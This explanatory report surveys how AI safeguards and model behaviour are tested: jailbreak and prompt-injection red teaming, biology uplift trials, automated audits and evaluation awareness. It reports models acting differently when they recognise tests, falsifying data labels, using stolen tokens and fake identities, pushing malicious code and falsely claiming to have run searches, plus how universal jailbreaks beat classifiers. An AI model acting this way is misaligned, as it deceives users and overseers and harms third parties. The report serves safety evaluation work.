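OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on 0.05% of that attacker's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it isn't an independent check on the model, and an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

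Wallace and colleagues designed some of their tests so that GPT-5.6 would be less able to pass by having seen similar attacks in training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some tasks out of training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests, well below 99.95%. Some of the shortfall comes from ambiguous scenarios and grading errors, which prevent any model from getting a perfect score. In the rebuilt contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded.

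After staff corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack OpenAI replayed from the human contest. People wrote those attacks independently of GPT-Red, but they wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. None of these figures comes from an attacker that was both independent of the training and free to adapt.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

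A year earlier, Anthropic had combined replayed attacks with human red teaming to justify a release. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covered classifiers that read conversations in real time and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because it expected someone building such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

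In automated tests, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases. The classifiers it was preparing for release blocked 99.7% of these cases and 98.3% of a set of attacks saved from an earlier bug bounty.

Anthropic's evidence from human testers came largely from tests of earlier classifiers. In a public challenge, people tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Even after getting seven answers, they each needed at least three more hours to get the last. In a previous study, 405 invited red teamers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

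The challenge produced 339 successes if one answer was enough to count, and four if all eight were required. Anthropic required all eight because, in its view, an attacker needs sustained help. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against anyone who could do harm with a few answers.

Bounty hunters and other red teamers also found several jailbreaks that worked against the newer classifiers, despite the classifiers' high scores in automated tests. Most produced vague or incomplete answers, and one gave novices no measurable help in a small trial. Anthropic had fixes for all the jailbreaks.

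Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it released differed from those in the public challenge. The released versions were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and either change could make them easier to beat. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the saved bounty attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had survived thousands of hours of red teaming. This is decent evidence that the new classifiers handled old attacks better, but it can't show how long people would need to beat them, because the saved attacks were developed against an early version.

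Another of Anthropic's experiments has the same limit. The company split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The later prompts' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic could build such a classifier in under an hour once it knew about a jailbreak. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the classifier trained on the earlier ones.

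### Expert hours

The time experts need to defeat safeguards measures how hard an attacker has to work, which a success rate often does not show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several such figures. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same finding. AISI nevertheless found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

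The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, put it at five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quoted only the five-hour figure would be reporting only its best-defended area. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies attributed gains in resistance to engineering effort.

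AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best of them on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the attack had not made the model less capable. It solved 10% with the safeguards on and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

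The final 0% comes from replaying a known attack after a repair. Four private organisations also searched for jailbreaks for over a month, and OpenAI fixed what they found before launch. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. These seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

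AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would lack this information, and without it the same people would probably have needed longer. The private organisations had similar access and, in many cases, experience with OpenAI's earlier models. The time such teams take is best read as an estimate of how long a well-informed specialist would need.

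The human experts also used automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after a model refused a request, AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 combined expert work with automated methods. An "expert hour" can therefore include a lot of automated work that the expert directed.

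### Which difference matters more

The table puts the results for each set of safeguards side by side. The figures in a row are often counted differently, so they are not directly comparable.

| Safeguards tested | Replayed attacks | Adaptive AI attacker | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 99.7% and 98.3% blocked | — | Several jailbreaks; an average of 50 hours to beat an earlier version |
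| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 2.5% succeeded | — | Beaten in 13 of 37 scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, prompt injection | None succeeded through connectors | GPT-Red found working attacks | — |
| GPT-5.6, prompt injection | None succeeded through connectors | Under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts in the rebuilt contest | — |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity jailbreaks | Best automated jailbreak solved no tasks after repairs | The same jailbreak solved 10% before repairs | Universal jailbreaks in every AISI round |

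Wallace and colleagues tested how much an attacking model gains from adapting its attacks. They gave one model, which they did not train further, the same number of queries whether it wrote each attack independently or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. It succeeded more often when it could see the results, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Similarly, in the rebuilt contest, GPT-5.5 matched people with a single untested attack and did much better once it could query the target.

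No comparable experiment isolates what human attackers add. GPT-Red did better than a human crowd at prompt injection, but AISI's experts found cybersecurity jailbreaks within hours in a system that OpenAI had searched with automated tools for hundreds of thousands of hours. In both cases, the human and automated attackers differed in access, time or the definition of success, and AISI's experts also had automated tools.

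On this evidence, whether attacks are fixed or adaptive matters more for testing safeguards than whether machines or people carry them out. A developer that can't get experts in time is better off running a strong automated attacker that adapts than replaying fixed attacks. If the safeguards protect against severe misuse, the GPT-5.6 results are a reason not to rely on automated attacks alone, since even the largest automated search missed jailbreaks that a well-informed team could find in an afternoon.

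## Testing dangerous capabilities: question sets and trials with people

Safeguards matter most when a model could help someone do serious harm. Developers usually start by measuring that ability with questions or tasks that a program can score. In biology, the best models now beat human experts on several of these tests. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could do with its help, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that.

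### What a high score shows

Each troubleshooting question on the Virology Capabilities Test comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything but could not consult colleagues or AI models. They got 22% right, according to Zhang and colleagues. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got 57%.

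This is strong evidence that the model knows things many virologists don't. However, experts wrote the questions, and an untrained person would have to know what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. The novice would still have to do the work by hand, which no written exam tests.

Errors also accumulate over a long project. If a model's advice is right 95% of the time at each of 20 independent steps, and nobody catches the mistakes, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. Because an exam needs an answer key, it mostly covers problems somebody has already solved. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could help invent a new kind of weapon.

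### Mythos Preview: flat scores and better protocols

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but still assessed its biology capabilities in detail. The system card of April 7, 2026 reports automated tests, trials with people and expert opinion on the same model.

In two of the automated tests, the model works as an agent to design a long virology project. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on these tests, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. The improvement was larger on the image-based virology exam, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 and Mythos Preview scored 0.57. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

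Anthropic also ran an uplift trial. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

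Critical failures fell by about a third between two models whose scores on the long tasks differed by two or three hundredths. Part of this contrast arises because the scores were already near the maximum. A rise from 0.91 to 0.94 looks small, but it removes a third of the marks that the model was still losing.

The trial was also small. In an earlier round, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, possibly because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet, but as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. If individual protocols varied by about three failures around the average, a gap of 2.3 between groups of this size would not be statistically significant.

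None of the protocols would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best from the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average were below 1.8. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the participants seem to have added little to the model's own work.

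More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, then rated how much the model would help somebody planning a catastrophic attack. On their scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means saving an expert meaningful time, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like consulting a world leader in the field. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The specialists liked how quickly the model could combine research from several fields. They complained that it tended to suggest complicated plans over simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as facts.

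In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly helped by the model, and they judged the results similar to those of earlier models. The clearest improvement in the human tests was therefore on a task with a published solution.

### When exams suggest more danger than practice shows

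The Active Site trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, found a gap in the other direction. Hong and colleagues set five tasks, including growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA, that together require the skills for a sensitive kind of virology. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other half could use only the internet. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

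Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

With so few successes, the main result can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The models probably helped somewhat, but much less than the forecasters expected.

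The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment more clearly than text does. Participants with AI ordered materials for the DNA task sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

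Models of the same generation helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology questions and tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87); accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts.

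Even on a computer, though, people using the models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with access to AI scored 25%. On another set, LAB-Bench, the best model scored 61% and the novices 42%. Benchmarks that test the model alone therefore overstate what such users achieve with it. But the novices beat the best model on one broad set of very hard questions. A malicious user could also have the model do the whole task.

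AI helped novices on every set except a long virology task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the model's value lies in finding the right source, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The laboratory trial has limits that could make AI look less dangerous than it is. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways the work was easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

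Tests of models' ability to do AI research have shown a similar gap. On every automated research task with an open-ended score, Mythos Preview passed the mark that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. But only one of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's daily experience than to the scores.

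### From scores to expert opinion

In its April card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests, leaving methods that involve "more fundamental uncertainty". The problem became clearer with the next two models, as the automated virology scores in the table changed little.

| Model | Long tasks | Image exam | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.48 | — |
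| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.81 and 0.94 | 0.57 | Median rating of 2 out of 4 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.56 | The strongest model they had evaluated |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.58 (revised exam) | Biologists' median of 2; no better than Mythos 5 |

Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on the automated tests, but the experts did not think it was weaker. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic attributed the lower scores on the long tasks to the model's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the scoring guide rewards, rather than to a loss of capability.

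Scores on the image exam can change with the software used to run it. Anthropic updated that software before testing Mythos 5.1, which raised Mythos 5's score from 0.56 to 0.59 and lowered Claude Opus 5's from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing the order of the two models. Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA-ordering test because its automatic scoring can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

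These tests mostly concern known weapons. It was harder to determine whether Mythos 5 could replace a world-leading specialist, which would meet the threshold for novel weapons.

The strongest sign of this came from an exercise on protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

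Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. Chance could also explain the ranking. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Both results are consistent with the model making up for most of the knowledge generalists lack, at least when planning on paper.

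Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances of success. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results because, in its experience, AI performs worse in real work than in tests. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs would work.

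Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, for much the same reasons. Members of a small panel can disagree widely. Two chemists found the model as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic restricted advanced biology research in the public versions of both models, which limits the harm if its judgement was wrong.

### Can anyone check the experts?

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card agreed in September 2026 that the model was probably below the threshold, but objected that the decision depended so heavily on a few people's opinions. They noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic had added no automated test for novel weapons since May. Their main concern was that no third party had assessed the biological evidence, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. Another commentator complained that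 formal tests had given way to impressions, which may be acceptable from a trusted developer but are a poor basis for regulation.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involves predicting and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the test, while the model had two hours and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. Their suspicion is plausible given earlier results, in which Mythos 5 improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it twice the tokens, up to 24 hours and reports of previous attempts. The reports may account for some of that gain.

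A small panel can also miss a dangerous model. In April, Anthropic said it would treat a model as plausibly able to help with novel weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top rating. If each expert independently has a 50% chance of giving that rating to a model that does have this ability, a 12-member panel will reach the threshold of four 93% of the time. If the chance is 25%, because the ability shows only in some specialties or with skilled prompting, the panel will reach the threshold only 35% of the time.

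Still, Anthropic has good reasons to use experts. Nobody has written an answer key for the novel-weapons threshold. Experts can also recognise a good short answer that loses marks under a rigid scoring guide, as apparently happened with Mythos 5. Reviewers have also been consistent in their criticisms, finding all three Mythos models overconfident and weak at producing new ideas. For Mythos 5, an outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte reached similar conclusions to Anthropic's other reviewers.

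These judgements are still hard to verify. As one of the April reviewers warned, experts may overrate a model outside their own field, where they are less likely to spot its mistakes. A third party with access to the transcripts and individual ratings could check whether Anthropic had summarised them fairly. To find out whether the experts were right about the designs, somebody would have to test harmless equivalents in a laboratory.

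### Giving each expert more conversations

Another weakness of expert work is that an expert has time for only a few conversations. Faculty and SecureBio developed a tool for biologists, the Automated Red-teaming Emulation System (ARES), to address this. The expert chooses a topic, and the tool generates conversations and scores them on criteria such as accuracy, detail and the scale of possible harm. It then uses the highest-scoring ones to guide its next batch of opening questions.

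In Clarke's comparison of ARES with an ordinary chat window, the seven biologists, all from SecureBio, tested two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. They used the two methods in different orders so that practice wouldn't favour one of them. They generally rated the models as riskier after using ARES, but the increase was consistently significant only for "willingness", which measures whether a model agrees to help with something hazardous and is closer to a test of safeguards than of capability.

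Ratings are also likely to be higher when people see hundreds of conversations instead of five, because the worst of hundreds will usually be worse than the worst of five. Seeing more conversations helps people find failures but makes the two sets of ratings hard to compare. Some participants still preferred working by hand for creative or subtle questions, where a single exchange could run to 50 messages. Clarke leaves open whether ARES would work on models with strong safeguards.

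### Hacking tests

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because a program can check whether an attack worked, without a laboratory or novices. This makes automated scores more meaningful, but models still score near the maximum on many of the tests, including some from the UK AI Security Institute. In a test based on the Firefox 147 browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded at least partially 98.4% of the time and fully 90% of the time.

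Models can still score higher on harder tests. ExploitGym contains 869 tasks, some of them impossible, and Mythos 5.1 solved 264. The most realistic tests need unpublished software flaws, which are expensive.

Developers can also test a model's hacking ability on real software. Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic withheld it from general release largely for that reason. Such tests measure the dangerous ability directly in hours or days instead of months, which biology tests cannot do. People still have to choose realistic targets and check the results, as OpenAI's experts did with GPT-6 Astra.

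### How far cheap tests err

For untrained people doing laboratory work, question sets overstate the danger. AI models made novices about 3.4 times as accurate on computer tests but only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, so the computer tests exaggerated the benefit by a factor of roughly 2.4. The uncertainty in the laboratory estimate alone allows a factor from 1.3 to 4.6. The two studies also used different people and tasks, so the factor is only a rough guide, and it applies to models from mid-2025.

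For trained people, the more serious error is missing improvements between models. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, scores on the long virology tasks rose by about 3%, while critical failures in biologists' protocols fell by 35%. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the scores fell, but experts saw a clear improvement. Nobody has measured how much the models would speed up experts' real work, so the size of this error is unknown.

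Hacking tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. Astra's success rate fell by about two-thirds when OpenAI switched to newer security flaws, so the original test had overstated its ability about threefold. Tests that give a model too few tokens understate its ability.

A high score in biology is therefore a reasonable basis for caution, even though it probably exaggerates what a novice could do with the model's help. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. Anthropic relied on comparable scores for Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, and probably reached the right conclusion, but such scores would have been a poor reason to skip expert testing of Mythos 5.

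## Testing behaviour when the model may recognise a test

Behavioural tests need many believable situations because failures can be rare. An agent that runs a laboratory's software, for example, might skip a safety check only once in a thousand jobs. Writing the situations by hand is slow, so Anthropic now has other models do most of this work. This is faster, but the models being tested increasingly recognise that the situations are artificial.

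### Audits run by other models

Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher starts with a seed, a short description of what to explore. For the laboratory question, an "auditor" model would write the agent's instructions, invent tools such as a command that starts a centrifuge, and send requests as the user. When the agent calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it on a fixed set of scales.

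Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version comes with more than 170 seeds, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Petri is meant for exploring, whereas Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour that the researcher has chosen. Bloom generates many scenarios, then reports how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is. Because the scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, the reported rate is not an estimate of how often users would see it.

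Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with human judgement. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* explains that people scored 40 transcripts by hand and 11 models then judged the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, which measures how closely its ordering of the transcripts matched the human ordering. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.93, and choosing the best of 11 judges on the same transcripts slightly inflates its correlation. A judge that scored every transcript two points too severely would still have a perfect rank correlation, so the result is better support for comparing models than for deciding whether one has crossed a fixed limit.

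Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from versions the company had instructed to behave oddly. Bloom did so for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but people who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so Bloom's result may have been correct.

These checks are reassuring about how Bloom's judge assesses transcripts, but they don't cover Petri's judge, which uses different scales. They also can't show whether a model would behave the same way outside the audit.

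### What recognition does to a score

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score describes its conduct under observation. Let *w* be the share of scenarios that the model recognises, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those, and *u* its rate in the rest. The audit reports

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*u*.

Suppose the laboratory agent skips the safety check 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of the audit's scenarios, the measured rate will be about 0.6%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, the true rate there is about 4.8%, eight times as high. Running ten times as many scenarios would only make the 0.6% estimate more precise. Discarding the transcripts in which the agent mentions a test helps, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

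There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic can suppress the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and repeat the audit. According to Longterm Wiki, doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Ivanov quotes Anthropic as finding "moderate increases" after it suppressed one such representation in Claude Opus 4.6. Random interference of the same kind had a much smaller effect, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increases.

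Telling a model about the test can also change what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. With one added sentence telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

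Recognising a test can make a model look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was for. For example, a model that thinks it is in a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would otherwise respect.

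Hsu and Arnesen then told agents that they were in a test, which made no significant difference to the success rate. Describing the test's purpose changed the rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting it in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed what the benchmark measured.

A tester therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one, or apply a standard correction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 because it reports how often the model recognised tests but does little to estimate how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

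### How often models notice

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have raised the possibility and then dismissed it. Anthropic's figure for its own audits of Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it counts only transcripts where an investigator with access to the model's internal activity linked the recognition to a concrete choice. The same measure was 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5, so recognition seems to be increasing.

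In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell ordinary use from tests by having it label real conversations and test material as "production" or "evaluation". The table compares the results with those for other models.

| Model | Setting | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | AISI test | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
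| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | Recognition shaped a choice | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo Research's tests | Reasoning mentioned an evaluation | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | Reasoning showed recognition | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | Reasoning showed recognition | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard benchmarks | Labelled the material a test | almost 100% |
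| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Labelled the material a test | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Replayed conversations | Labelled the material a test | 5.1% |

The GPT-5.2 rows are the clearest evidence that standard suites are easier to recognise than realistic material. They exaggerate the problem for safety testing, though, because the benchmarks included coding suites made mostly of synthetic examples, while OpenAI builds many of its own safety tests from real conversations. GPT-5.2 was also answering a direct question, and what models bring up unprompted is more relevant. That gap was wide too. According to The Decoder, models reasoned about oversight in up to 76% of runs on standard tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

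None of these comparisons includes an expert probing a model freely. A biologist's questions may look more like ordinary use than a benchmark does, but someone searching for failures also asks odd questions. In the nearest available evidence, Astra mentioned an evaluation far more often in Apollo's tests than in OpenAI's replay of ordinary coding work. The comparison is rough because the tasks and counting methods differed, but it gives no reason to think that specialists' scenarios are hard to recognise as tests.

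Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and changes meant to make its automated tests more realistic. The improvement in realism is hard to measure because an auditor can abandon a conversation when the model's replies describe it as looking like a test. If the next attempt produces no such reply, the recognition rate depends on whether researchers count the abandoned one.

### Evaluators who would not draw a conclusion

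Apollo could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of the tests was "so strong", according to Longterm Wiki. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had tested the model for only three days and Astra was frequently aware of the tests.

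A model may also behave worse because it recognises a test. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise, with methods that included inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. AISI could not tell how far this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that no real people were involved, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

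An incident during AISI's own testing is a reason not to excuse harmful behaviour too readily when a model seems to believe its situation is simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with its task. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

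Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Signs that a model recognised the test would then mainly weaken the evidence from good results, which developers need to support a release. Later models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test.

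### Replaying real work

A test made from real user requests should be harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI takes a recent conversation with an older model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for misbehaviour. Testers don't have to invent scenarios or guess which situations will cause trouble.

Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they acted on have since changed. Letting a new model act on live systems could also do damage. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it then stood and a record of past tool calls. In an early test, a judge was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model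 lacked that access. For Astra, the judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind that a reasonable user would strongly object to, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, apparently without permission.

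Astra showed signs of recognising the simulation more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have made it look better than it was. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed recognition, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Recognition stated in Astra's reasoning doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unstated recognition still could.

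OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of this method. As with a test suite, a developer builds the software once, then pays for computing power for each model. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of just under $2 per attempt, 54,218 tasks would cost about $100,000 per model, excluding the simulated tools and the grading. This is only a rough guide, since OpenAI regenerates just the last turn of each task. The developer also needs a large store of recent user data. OpenAI removes identifying details and, for ChatGPT, uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

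Developers can check replay's predictions after release, which they can't do with most safety tests. OpenAI registered forecasts in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 and later checked them. It made similar comparisons retrospectively for earlier models. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 15 in 100,000 might turn out to be 10, but a few were much further off. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, replay predicted the new rates better than OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts did. Replay would also have revealed a fault that OpenAI had not been looking for, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and told users that it had run a search.

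Outside evaluators can't see a developer's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 chats from the public WildChat collection. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. That is accurate enough to spot a large change, though people who agree to share their chats may avoid the sensitive subjects where some failures occur.

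OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A developer worried about rare but disastrous behaviour therefore still needs people or automated attackers to search for it.

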